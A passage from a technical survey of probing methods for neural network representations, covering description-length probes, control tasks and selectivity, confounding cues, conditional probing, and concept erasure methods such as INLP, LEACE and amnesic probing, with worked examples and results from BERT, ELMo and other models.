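Voita and Titov use a score that penalises memorising. They imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels and must transmit them in as few bits as possible. If both had the trained probe, a label to which it gave probability p would take −log₂ p bits to send, so confident correct predictions would take few bits. But the receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so the sender must transmit that too, directly or indirectly.

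A two-part code sends the probe's weights θ first and then the labels y₁ to yₙ:

description length = L(θ) − Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | hᵢ)

L(θ) is the number of bits for the weights and hᵢ is the activation for example i. Sending every weight precisely would be very expensive, so Voita and Titov use a variational code. The two sides agree in advance on a probability distribution α over the weights, and training produces a new distribution β, which is narrow for weights that need precise values and wide for the others. The description length is then

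KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | hᵢ)]

where E is the average over weights drawn from β. The first term is the cost of the probe. A weight whose value hardly matters can stay close to α and costs almost nothing.

This method also removes units that the probe doesn't need. Voita and Titov's probe started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. For part of speech at ELMo's layer 1, the trained probe kept 55 units in its first hidden layer and 35 in its second. For the control task, it kept 272 and 260.

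The online code avoids sending weights. The two sides agree on the probe's design, training method and random seed, and divide the examples into blocks that end at examples t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_S = n. The sender transmits the first block without a probe, at log₂ K bits per label if there are K possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, and they retrain on everything sent so far after each block:

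description length = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels in block i + 1), summed from i = 1 to S − 1

Here θᵢ are the weights after training on the first tᵢ examples. Voita and Titov used eleven blocks, the first with 0.1% of the data and the last with half of it.

A small invented example has 16 words, four possible parts of speech, and blocks that end at words 4, 8 and 16. At layer A, the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 after four words and 0.9 after eight. At layer B it learns more slowly, and the probabilities are 0.25 and 0.5.

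| Block | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Words 1–4, no probe | 4 × 2 = 8 bits | 4 × 2 = 8 bits |
| Words 5–8 | 4 × 1 = 4 bits | 4 × 2 = 8 bits |
| Words 9–16 | 8 × 0.15 = 1.2 bits | 8 × 1 = 8 bits |
| Total | 13.2 bits | 24 bits |

Without a probe, encoding the labels would take 32 bits. Probes trained on all 16 words might be equally accurate at both layers, but encoding the labels takes little more than half as many bits with layer A as with the other layer. The online code therefore includes Zhang and Bowman's comparison of large and small training sets, and the variational code includes Hewitt and Liang's comparison of large and small probes.

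Description length was also more stable than accuracy across random seeds. With one seed, accuracy was higher at ELMo's layer 1 (97.48%) than at layer 2 (97.31%), but with another it was lower at layer 1 (97.38%) than at layer 2 (97.48%). Description length was shorter at layer 1 with all five seeds.

Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version that kept its embeddings but had random weights above them. At layer 1, part-of-speech accuracy was only modestly higher for the trained network (97.8%) than for the random one (95.7%), but the online code was about 50% longer for the random network (294 kilobits, compared with 192).

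The two codes mostly give similar results, but they sometimes differ on which layer is best. For classifying names, such as those of people and places, the variational code is shorter at layer 1 than at layer 2 (27 kilobits against 30), while the online code is slightly shorter at layer 2 (26 against 27). The best layer for classifying the relation between two things also depends on the code. A study that uses description length to identify which layer best encodes a feature should therefore state which code it used.

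### The disagreement about ELMo's layers

For part of speech, the variational code, accuracy and the gap between real and control accuracy give different impressions of the same network. Voita and Titov's results for the probe with two hidden layers were:

| Layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Gap | Code, real | Code, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | −2.6 | 163 kilobits | 267 kilobits |
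| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 5.6 | 85 kilobits | 470 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 7.9 | 103 kilobits | 612 kilobits |

At layer 0, the probe does better on random labels than on real ones. The embedding identifies the word but contains no information about its context, and only the real labels depend on context. Description length still distinguishes the two tasks, because memorising the random labels takes many more bits.

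Layer 1 has the highest accuracy and the shortest code for the real task, while layer 2 has the largest gap between real and control accuracy. From layer 1 to layer 2, real accuracy falls by 0.2 points and control accuracy by 2.5, so the gap grows by 2.3 points only because the random labels become harder to predict. The accuracy of Hewitt and Liang's linear probe also fell, from 97.2% to 96.6%, while its selectivity, their term for this gap, rose from 26.0 to 31.4.

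Hewitt and Liang offer an alternative hypothesis for the slightly higher accuracy of the probe on layer 1. Layer 1 is closer to the embeddings, so word identity is easier to read there, and word identity is a strong clue to part of speech. The probe may be more accurate because of this clue rather than because layer 1 represents part of speech better. The results do not prove this. Testing probes only on words absent from their training data would be a more direct check.

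Code length favours layer 1 and selectivity favours layer 2 because selectivity subtracts the control. Selectivity measured in bits, as the control code length minus the real code length, would also favour layer 2, at 509 kilobits compared with 385 for layer 1. The scores on the real task measure how easily a probe can predict part of speech from everything in the activation, including word identity. The difference from the control also depends on how hard word identity is to read from the activation.

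Selectivity can therefore rise without the feature becoming easier to decode, as with the lemma probes during training. Separate curves for the real and control tasks are more informative about when a network encodes a feature than a single selectivity curve.

The pattern is also less general than Hewitt and Liang suggest when they describe layer 2 as more selective for every probe and both tasks. On their second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the simplest probe was slightly more selective on layer 1 (6.7 against 6.2) and more accurate there (89.7% against 84.5%).

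### Objections to selectivity

Pimentel and colleagues favour larger probes because they give better estimates of mutual information. They object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is a legitimate part of learning a language. Speakers need to know facts about individual words as well as general rules. Nothing about the form of "dog" marks it as a noun, for example, so a speaker has to memorise this. Choosing the most selective probe therefore means choosing one that is bad at memorising such facts. On the grammatical task, Pimentel and colleagues would prefer the probe with a hidden layer because it is more accurate, despite its low selectivity.

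This is a good argument against using selectivity to choose a probe, but it is weaker against using selectivity as a warning, because researchers still need to know whether the facts about individual words came from the network or from the probe's training labels.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether the probe alone is responsible for accuracy on the control task. The study compared ordinary probes with a method that prompts the language model itself to predict the labels. Prompting was the worst method by selectivity, although the study's other experiments suggested otherwise. The study argues that if the probe alone were responsible, it should learn the random labels from any network, including an untrained one. The ELMo results already cast doubt on that assumption, because the same linear probe got 71.2% of the control labels right at layer 1 but only 65.2% at layer 2. Control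 accuracy depends on how clearly the activations identify words as well as on the probe's capacity.

Pimentel and colleagues' alternative, which they used when they compared BERT with fastText, was to keep the real labels and replace the activations with something less informative. They call this replacement a control function. Zhu and Rudzicz argued that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent. If selectivity is measured in cross-entropy, it is

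H(control) − H(real) = I(T; R) − Δ

where I(T; R) is the mutual information, as before, and the error is

Δ = KL(real) − KL(control) + constant

Each KL term measures how far a probe's probabilities are from the true ones. The error for control functions has the same form without the constant. Both methods therefore work well when the probe fits the real task and the control about equally well, but neither KL term can be calculated.

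The derivation assumes that the random labels are independent of the activations. Hewitt and Liang's labels are not, because the activation identifies the word and the word determines the label. When comparing probes on a single layer, this dependence only changes the constant, so the argument still applies. The KL terms can differ between layers, as they probably do in ELMo.

The experimental support is weaker than Zhu and Rudzicz suggest. They trained probes for part of speech with more than 10,000 settings in English, French and Spanish and ranked them by both criteria. The rank correlations were 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because it is similar to the correlation between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same control, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.18. But all of these correlations are low, so a setting's rank by one criterion is a poor guide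 to its rank by the other. Both criteria did favour a small amount of weight decay.

### Controls in current studies

Control tasks for words are hard to adapt to other features. Belinkov points out that it is unclear what the equivalent would be for a property of a whole sentence, since most sentences occur only once and there is nothing to memorise. Recent studies instead use controls designed for what a probe could exploit in their own data.

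In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether inserting an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help the model reach the right answer directly. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, which a probe can predict only from position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. The probes detect more than position, since all 50 in the main experiments did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, with an average difference in AUROC of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

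*Refit the Probe* (2026) studies networks that track a changing state, such as whether a sequence has contained an odd or even number of ones. Its control swaps whole label series between sequences, which preserves patterns over time. Control accuracy stayed at its baseline in every layer, so subtracting it cannot change which layer looks best, and the difficulty with ELMo does not arise.

Other studies use both random labels and untrained networks as controls. *Inside the Loop* (2026) probes transformers that pass activations through the same layers several times while following a chain of links. Probes on an untrained network stayed within 0.8 percentage points of chance, which is about 6%, so the input alone does not reveal the answer, whereas for the molecules it did. The shuffled-label control is less reassuring, because those probes scored up to 19%.

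*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) calls a feature decodable if a probe can predict it, but emergent only if the probe does better than it does on an untrained network with the same architecture. This baseline is especially important because the study trains the word embeddings along with the probe, so even the untrained network can adapt to the task.

When the score is R², a probe that has fitted noise can score below zero, because it can do worse than always predicting the average. Subtracting a negative control score makes selectivity higher than the probe's real score. This happened in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) on tasks that involve the frequency of word sequences, because none of the test sequences had occurred in training. In the same study, selectivity was negative for two grammatical features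 that depend more on context than on the word, but it still rose steadily as the language model trained. Dating a feature to the first checkpoint with positive selectivity could miss this improvement.

Negative control scores can also change which layer scores best. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) probed ten language models for 58 properties of words, such as how concrete or emotionally positive people judge them to be. As a control, they shuffled the ratings among the words, which gave R² values between −0.58 and −0.01. In the five encoder models, which include BERT, the best layer was in the last fifth of the layers in about 30% of cases by R², but in only 7% by selectivity.

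The control scores must have been more negative in the earlier layers for selectivity to move the best layer away from the end. This means that probes there overfitted more when the labels were random, and subtracting the control scores turned that overfitting into higher selectivity. The test words were not in the training set, so memorisation could not have raised the original R², and any overfitting to the real ratings had already lowered it. The original scores are therefore probably the better guide to which layer is best in these models.

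## Controls for features that occur together

Even a probe that memorises nothing can respond to the wrong feature. If most cows in a set of photographs stand on grass, a probe for cows can score well at the first layer where grass is easy to decode. The layer sweep then shows where the network encodes grass. Random-label controls cannot reveal this, because random labels are unrelated to grass.

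Word identity can similarly confound probes for part of speech. *Beyond Decodability* points out that a probe may detect the word and get its part of speech as a by-product.

Objects in images often appear with particular backgrounds. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, sorted ImageNet photographs into nine classes, such as dog, insect and fish, and removed the objects. Networks trained on the remaining backgrounds identified the class 40–50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Backgrounds could therefore account for part of the early improvement of object probes in networks such as ResNet-50.

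Linear probes can also use background information that trained networks keep. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) pasted objects onto backgrounds and found that CLIP's vector for the combined picture was close to the sum of an object part and a background part. According to *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), CLIP often labels pictures with railway tracks as trains even when they show an unrelated object.

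### Syntax probes and neighbouring words

Grammatically linked words are often next to each other, so a syntax probe can do well by linking neighbours. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, tested how much this matters. They used the structural probe, which recovers a syntax tree from distances between activations, and an extension, the polar probe, which also predicts the type and direction of each link. They trained both on layer 16 of Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and the 24-layer BERT, using ordinary English sentences from the web.

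For each true link, Diego-Simón and colleagues recorded the distance between the words in the sentence, the link's depth in the tree and how unexpected the words were to the language model. Accuracy fell with distance and depth but hardly changed with unexpectedness. Because these properties can vary together in natural text, the researchers also generated 80,000 sentences to separate their effects. In "The mouse quickly and silently moves", for example, the adverbs separate the verb from its subject without adding another noun. A distance of three words reduced accuracy on the link between subject and verb by 40 percentage points.

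The number of words between a subject and its verb mattered more than how deeply their clause was nested. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the deepest clause is "the fox protects", whose subject and verb are adjacent. The probes did better on such inner clauses than on outer ones. For these adjacent words, distances between the raw activations worked as well as the trained probes.

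The polar probe also made errors when another noun came between the subject and the verb. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", it tended to link the verb to both nouns, which produces a wrong tree. It made more errors when the noun next to the verb matched the subject in number, and when the verb had the wrong form.

The probes still did far better than a baseline that links words by distance alone, so they detect more than how close words are. Some of the errors may come from the language models, which may not represent every tree correctly. But the bias adds to the doubt about the order that *Derivational Probing* reports for BERT, which could reflect the distance between words. Comparing only links of the same length at every layer would help separate grammar from distance.

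### Question words and Bloom's taxonomy

Bloom's taxonomy sorts educational tasks into six levels: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) tested whether language models encode these levels. They collected 1,128 questions, 188 per level, and probed the last token of each question at every layer of four models. They considered the feature encoded from the first layer where the probe reached at least 90% accuracy, which was layer 2 in a Qwen model, layer 4 in Llama and DeepSeek models, and layer 11 in a Gemma model.

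Accuracy was already well above the chance level of 16.7% in the earliest layers. Raimondi and Gabbrielli attribute this to wording, since "define" is typical of the first level and "design" of the last. To measure the effect, they trained classifiers on the text alone. A classifier using word counts, weighted towards rarer words, reached 73%, and one using sentence embeddings from a separate model reached 62%. Question length did not differ significantly between levels, although the p-value of 0.053 was just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

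With a threshold of 60%, wording alone would have been enough to count the level as encoded. The 90% threshold is well above both text baselines, and Raimondi and Gabbrielli conclude that the models encode more than surface wording.

The 17-point gap does not establish that conclusion, though it is plausible. A language model gives related words such as "list" and "name" similar vectors, so a probe can apply what it learns about one to the other, while a classifier based on word counts has to learn each word separately. Sentence embeddings also capture such similarities, but they may represent a question's topic better than its form. The probes' errors also suggest that phrasing matters. They mostly confused neighbouring levels, but they sometimes confused "apply" with "create", two levels whose questions are often phrased as commands.

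The study shows that the average activations for neighbouring levels move farther apart in deeper layers, which is evidence that does not depend on a probe. However, questions with different wording would also have different averages, and activations often grow from layer to layer, which increases the distances between the averages.

### Balanced data

The most direct remedy is to remove the correlation between the feature and the cue. Researchers collect equal numbers of examples of each combination, such as cows on grass, cows on sand, horses on grass and horses on sand, so that the cue alone does not predict the label.

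Testing a probe on a balanced set shows whether it has learned a feature that occurs with the target instead of the target itself. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), for example, uses training photographs in which gender matches hair colour in 98% of cases, and a balanced test set of 1,000 photographs. A classifier that chose between two hair colours by gender alone would be 98% accurate on photographs similar to the training set, but 50% accurate on the balanced set.

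A probe may score low on a balanced test even when the layer encodes the feature, because the probe may have learned the easier cue instead. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) demonstrates this with Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds that usually match. With the backgrounds replaced by plain grey, networks trained on the unbalanced pictures identified the birds with close to 94% accuracy even on their worst group, so they had learned to recognise birds even though backgrounds influenced their predictions. To measure when a network encodes a feature, researchers therefore need to balance the probe's training data as well as its test data.

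If balanced examples are scarce, researchers can make counterfactual ones by changing the cue and keeping the feature, or the reverse. Xiao and colleagues cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from random classes. Because cutting and pasting leaves traces that might affect accuracy, they made a second set with new backgrounds from the object's own class. Networks trained on nine object classes were 13 to 22 percentage points less accurate with random backgrounds than with matching ones. After training on random backgrounds, a network classified background-only images with just 15% accuracy. These experiments tested whole networks, but researchers could use the same images with a probe at each layer.

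Probes for more abstract features may rely on topic. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* notes that probes trained to detect whether a statement is true often end up detecting truth about one subject, such as geography. It therefore trains its truth probe on a balanced mixture of statements about cities, translations from Spanish and counterfactual statements. A mixture reduces the influence of any one topic, but the probe may still fail on topics outside it.

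### Held-out words, templates and objects

A random split usually puts examples with the same cue in both the training and test sets. To prevent this, researchers can use a grouped split, in which they choose a cue the probe should not rely on, such as the word, the sentence template or the kind of object, and put all examples that share it in the same set. Acharya and colleagues used grouped splits for their letter probes, as did Chen and colleagues for their colour probes. For Bloom's taxonomy, a useful split would train probes on questions with "define" and test them on questions with "list".

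Grouped splits cannot remove a cue that the groups share. A tense probe tested on new verbs can still use the ending "-ed", and a probe tested on new species of waterbird can still use the water in the background.

Researchers can check whether a concept probe relies on features that often accompany the concept by training a second probe to detect those features. *Probing the Probes* (2025) does this with examples that contain the accompanying features but lack the concept. Comparisons with these deliberately misaligned probes showed that ordinary concept probes were often accurate but relied heavily on the accompanying features.

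The fitting method can also influence which cue a probe uses. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) fits its linear classifiers for Waterbirds with L-BFGS and notes that stochastic gradient descent can find very different solutions, some of which are more accurate on the worst-performing group.

### Conditional probing

A baseline built on surface features, such as the word counts for Bloom's taxonomy, shows how well those features alone predict the label. But subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's can hide what a layer adds. If a layer encodes part of speech only for ambiguous words such as "walk", and no longer encodes which word it received, a probe on it would do worse than a list of each word's usual part of speech, because most words are unambiguous. The difference would be negative even though the layer contains information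 that the list lacks.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the baseline to both probes. One probe receives the baseline B joined to the activation R, and the other receives B joined to a vector of zeros:

conditional score = score([B; R]) − score([B; 0])

The activation then gets credit only for what it adds to B. If the score is the negative cross-entropy, the difference estimates the conditional form of usable information about the label T:

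I_V(R → T | B) = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, R)

Hewitt and colleagues applied linear probes to RoBERTa, with layer 0 as the baseline. For part of speech with 17 categories, their published cross-entropies give these gains over layer 0, in bits:

| Layer | Gain by subtraction | Gain by conditional probing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.191 | 0.194 |
| 2 | 0.217 | 0.220 |
| 4 | 0.219 | 0.226 |
| 8 | 0.207 | 0.227 |
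| 12 | 0.175 | 0.219 |

Conditional probing moves the peak from layer 4 to layer 8. Subtraction shows a fifth of the gain disappearing by layer 12, whereas conditional probing shows a loss of only about 4%. The apparent decline in the later layers came mostly from information already available at layer 0. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that part of speech remains accessible at deeper layers than earlier probes suggested.

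The exact layer of the new peak matters little, because layers 4 to 10 differ by at most 0.002 bits. Conditional probing also barely changes the beginning of the curve, and layer 2 is the first layer within 5% of the peak with either method. Earlier probing results were therefore less accurate about how long RoBERTa keeps part of speech accessible than about when it first encodes it.

Conditional probing reduced the differences between layers for grammatical links between words, but it did not change the pattern across layers for names or sentence sentiment.

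Conditional probing also helps test Hewitt and Liang's suggestion that word identity explains the advantage of ELMo's layer 1 over layer 2 for part of speech. Subtraction gave gains of 0.20 bits at layer 1 and 0.16 at layer 2, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. So word identity explains about half of the difference, and layer 1 keeps a small advantage.

Conditional probing controls only for information that the chosen probe can extract from the baseline. A word's embedding may contain information that a linear probe cannot use. If layer 1 makes that information linearly decodable, conditional probing counts it as new, so a gain at layer 1 may still come from the word itself.

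### Predicting activations from features

Conditional probing still does not show how much of an activation each feature accounts for. The encoding probe in *Beyond Decodability* measures this with a linear regression that predicts the activation from a vector y of the example's known features:

h ≈ Wy + b

The score is the unexplained variance, which is 1 − R². To measure a feature's contribution, the study removes the feature from y, refits the regression and calculates the increase:

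contribution = unexplained variance without the feature − unexplained variance with all features

Removing part of speech does not change the error if word identity already accounts for everything that part of speech could explain, so a rise in error means that part of speech contributes something the other features cannot replace. Contributions measured this way are on a common scale, unlike the accuracies of two ordinary probes.

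The study applied this to BERT and to versions of wav2vec2, a speech model, using about 180,000 text tokens and 230,000 short frames of audio. The lexical features were fastText vectors, and the syntactic features included part of speech, grammatical links and tree depth. In BERT, removing either set increased the error at every layer, and the increase was larger for the lexical features. The speech models showed the same pattern with smaller effects. Training wav2vec2 to transcribe speech increased the contributions of both feature sets.

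The study concludes that the models encode syntax beyond what word identity explains. This is probably true, but the test does not fully separate syntax from other information. The syntactic feature set also included the word's position and the sentence's length, so part of its contribution may not come from grammar. The fastText vectors are also an imperfect substitute for word identity, since a linear classifier could predict part of speech from them only 63% of the time. The part-of-speech labels may therefore have supplied information about words that the regression could not get from fastText.

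For speech, the study compared ordinary probes with encoding probes. In the original wav2vec2, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy at the best layer and the speech sound with 70.3%, with each label weighted equally. But at every layer, removing speaker identity from the encoding probe's inputs raised the error less than removing the speech sounds or the acoustic measurements. Speaker identity had the largest effect only in the top layers of the version trained to identify speakers.

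The size of a feature set also affects its contribution. Compressing the lexical features for wav2vec2 from 100 numbers to 25, the size of the acoustic set, reduced their contribution to about 57% of its original value. According to the study, rankings of different features should therefore be treated with caution, while comparisons of the same feature across models are more reliable.

### Subtracting surface differences

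Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, developed a control for a case where the cues are especially strong. The aim was to detect whether a language model had seen a benchmark's questions during training. A probe tries to separate possibly seen texts from texts the model has not seen, but any difference in topic or style will help it. Braun therefore measures the accuracy of a classifier that uses only nuisance features, such as text length, short character sequences and layer-0 embeddings. The excess at layer ℓ is

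Δ_ℓ = A_ℓ − A_nuisance

where A is the average of the accuracies for the two groups. On WikiMIA, a dataset that separates older from newer Wikipedia texts, nuisance features alone gave about 86%.

Braun found that this subtraction fails. In simulations where the model had memorised nothing, a test based on the largest excess gave false alarms 3% of the time with 96 nuisance features and 99% of the time with 1,200. The nuisance classifier became less accurate because it had more features to fit with the same number of examples, so the excess grew.

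The corrected method looks at how accuracy changes across layers instead of its overall level. It also estimates what surface differences alone would produce, by dividing the unseen texts into two groups that differ on a surface property. If P_ℓ is the accuracy of a probe that separates these two groups, the test statistic is

T = Σ w_ℓ (A_ℓ − P_ℓ)

The weights w_ℓ sum to zero, so adding the same amount to every A_ℓ changes nothing, and the size of the nuisance set no longer matters.

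On WikiMIA, the P_ℓ curves varied across layers by 13 percentage points in one Pythia model and 29 in another, with a peak in the middle of the network. When the groups were well matched, the range was only 3 to 4 points. Surface differences between groups can produce a middle-layer peak even when the feature under study is absent, so subtracting the same baseline from every layer is not enough in any layer sweep.

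The correction adds uncertainty. In tests on deliberately contaminated models, the estimated correction varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the test statistic did under random relabelling. When Braun accounted for this, the p-value of the only significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

### Unnamed and inseparable cues

All these controls work only for cues the researcher thinks of. A dataset balanced for background can still be unbalanced for lighting, and a split that holds out verbs can still have the same sentence templates in the training and test data. Braun acknowledges that a positive excess shows only that the probe did better than the chosen nuisance features, and recommends publishing the list of those features so that others can add to it.

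Identifying the cue does not help separate two features that always occur together. If every past-tense verb in a dataset ended in "-ed" and no present-tense verb did, the labels for tense and for the ending would be identical, and so would the probes trained on them. Conditional probing with the ending as the baseline would find no additional information about tense at any layer, even in a network that represented tense separately. In an encoding probe, removing either feature would leave the error unchanged, because the other would provide the same information.

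Irregular verbs such as "sang" are in the past tense but don't end in "-ed", but a probe can learn little from such exceptions when they are rare. If the two features agree in 98% of 1,000 examples, only 20 examples can distinguish them. With no exceptions, the probe's scores are the same whichever of the two features the network represents.

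## Experiments that remove or change the probed feature

Even if a probe passes every control so far and detects tense rather than word endings, its score does not show that the network uses tense. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses. Researchers test these hypotheses by changing the activations, running the rest of the network and checking how the output changes.

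### Decoding a feature the network doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on data in which a feature could not help with the task because it never varied. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To hold tense constant, they kept only the 69,652 sentence pairs, out of 392,702, in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They trained a comparison network on equally many pairs with mixed tenses. They did the same for the number of the subject and of the object, keeping only singular ones.

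They then froze the networks and trained probes with one hidden layer on sentences in which the feature did vary. The words that carried the feature differed between the probe's training and test sets, so the probe could not succeed by memorising them. Guessing would give 50%. These are the results for an LSTM that reads each sentence in both directions and averages its activations:

| Feature | Probe accuracy, feature varied in training | Probe accuracy, feature held constant |
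|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which were pretrained on other text. When a network of the same type was trained on the full collection but started with random word vectors, probe accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even with random vectors, accuracy was almost the same whether tense had varied in the training data (63.8%) or not (63.1%).

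The automatic tense labels used for filtering agreed with the probing dataset's labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained. A second experiment avoided this problem by using artificial data. Each example was a pair of strings made of the letters a and b, and the second string "followed" from the first if both began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues then inserted a c at a random position after the first letter in a random half of the strings. Probes detected the c well above chance, even though it was irrelevant to the answer. They did worse on networks with smaller activation vectors, which suggests that networks with spare capacity retain information the task doesn't require.

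A layer sweep can therefore give a clear curve for a feature that plays no part in the task.

### Erasing a feature by projection

Concept erasure edits activations so that a probe can no longer predict a feature, ideally while changing little else. The simplest method is the one Sanghavi used for depth, which removes an activation's component along the weights w of a fitted probe:

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

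The result lies in the probe's nullspace, the directions at right angles to w. The six verbs from the first section illustrate the effect. One probe that separates past from present uses unit 2 − unit 1, so its weights are (−1, 1). Another uses 2 × unit 2 − unit 1, so its weights are (−1, 2). This second probe also classifies all six correctly, because its score is at least 3 for every past form and at most 2 for every present form.

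| Verb | Original activation | After removing (−1, 1) | After removing (−1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| walked | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.6, 0.8) |
| walks | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (2.0, 1.0) |
| sang | (2, 3) | (2.5, 2.5) | (2.8, 1.4) |
| sings | (3, 2) | (2.5, 2.5) | (3.2, 1.6) |
| took | (3, 4) | (3.5, 3.5) | (4.0, 2.0) |
| takes | (4, 3) | (3.5, 3.5) | (4.4, 2.2) |

Removing (−1, 1) makes the two forms of each verb identical but keeps the three verbs apart, which is the ideal result. After removing (−1, 2), each past form still has slightly lower values than its present form, and a new probe can classify four of the six forms correctly. Projecting again with the new probe removes the only direction left, so all six forms end up at (0, 0) and the verb's identity is lost along with its tense.

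*Null It Out* (2020) turned this repetition into a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It fits a probe, projects, fits a new probe to the result and continues, so that the complete edit is a product of projections:

P = P_m … P₁P₀

The paper repeats the projection because several directions often carry part of the same information, so a new probe can usually recover some of the feature after one projection. The verbs also show that each further round can delete other information.

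### Erasing a feature in one step

*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated fitting with a formula. Its condition is that the edited activations have zero covariance with the label. For a feature with two labels, this means that both classes have the same average activation. Among all edits of the form Ah + c that meet the condition, LEACE picks the one with the smallest expected squared change to the activations. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) writes it in the form

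h′ = h − Σ^½ P Σ^−½ (h − μ)

where μ is the average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the units vary together. Reading from the right, Σ^−½ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the direction in which the rescaled class averages differ, and Σ^½ undoes the rescaling. If δ is the difference between the two class averages and Σ has an inverse, this simplifies to

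h′ = h − [δ·Σ⁻¹(h − μ) / δ·Σ⁻¹δ] δ

LEACE moves every activation parallel to the line between the class averages, by an amount that makes the averages coincide. For the six verbs, δ is (−1, 1), and LEACE gives the results in the middle column above. A variant called Oracle LEACE also uses the label of each example it edits, which allows an even smaller change.

Once the averages are equal, a linear probe can't achieve lower cross-entropy than a constant guess, for the same reason as with XOR in the section on information theory. This property is called linear guardedness. As with XOR, accuracy can still be above chance, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that AUROC can be too. Non-linear rules may recover the feature completely.

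An earlier method, Mean Projection, projects out δ. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared it with 35 rounds of INLP for removing gender from word vectors. One projection protected against linear probes about as well as INLP and changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less. Most of INLP's other effects appeared in rounds after gender was already protected against linear probes, so they probably came from deleting other information.

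### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which features BERT needs to predict words. They removed a feature from the last layer's activations, passed the result to BERT's output stage and measured how often it still predicted the right word. To check that any drop in accuracy wasn't just due to losing dimensions, they also removed the same number of random directions. In the first experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was 94%.

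| Feature | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word accuracy, feature removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical link | 738 | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 585 | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 264 | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
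| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes predicted the start and end of phrases about 25 percentage points more accurately than always guessing the most common label, yet removing either feature did not reduce the model's accuracy. Removing the type of name lowered the model's accuracy by 11 points, although the probe for it was only 7 points better than the same baseline.

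Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy is unrelated to a feature's importance for word prediction (p = 0.87). The results for phrase boundaries support only the weaker claim that high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee importance. The correlation is weak evidence because, with six features, it would be significant only if the two rankings were nearly identical. It also uses the total loss in word accuracy, which for grammatical links mostly reflects the removal of 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. If the features are instead ranked by how much more their removal hurts accuracy than removing random directions does, the rank correlation with probe accuracy is about 0.58. That isn't significant either, but it gives little reason to think the two are unrelated.

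In a second control, Elazar and colleagues restored the missing labels by attaching a short vector for the correct label to each edited activation and training the output stage to use it. Word accuracy recovered to more than 92% for every feature except grammatical links, where it reached only 74%, so erasing grammatical links must have removed other information too. The control can somewhat overstate the recovery, because the extra training alone can improve accuracy by a few percentage points.

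The kinds of mistakes BERT made are better evidence that it relies on part of speech. In another experiment, BERT had to infer a masked word from context. Removing part-of-speech information (12 labels) reduced accuracy from 82% to 17% for determiners such as "the" and from 78% to 4% for conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. BERT began to put content words where function words belonged, for example "rotate" instead of "and". Out of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it replaced 3,982 with nouns or verbs, up from 200 before the removal.

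### Removing a feature layer by layer

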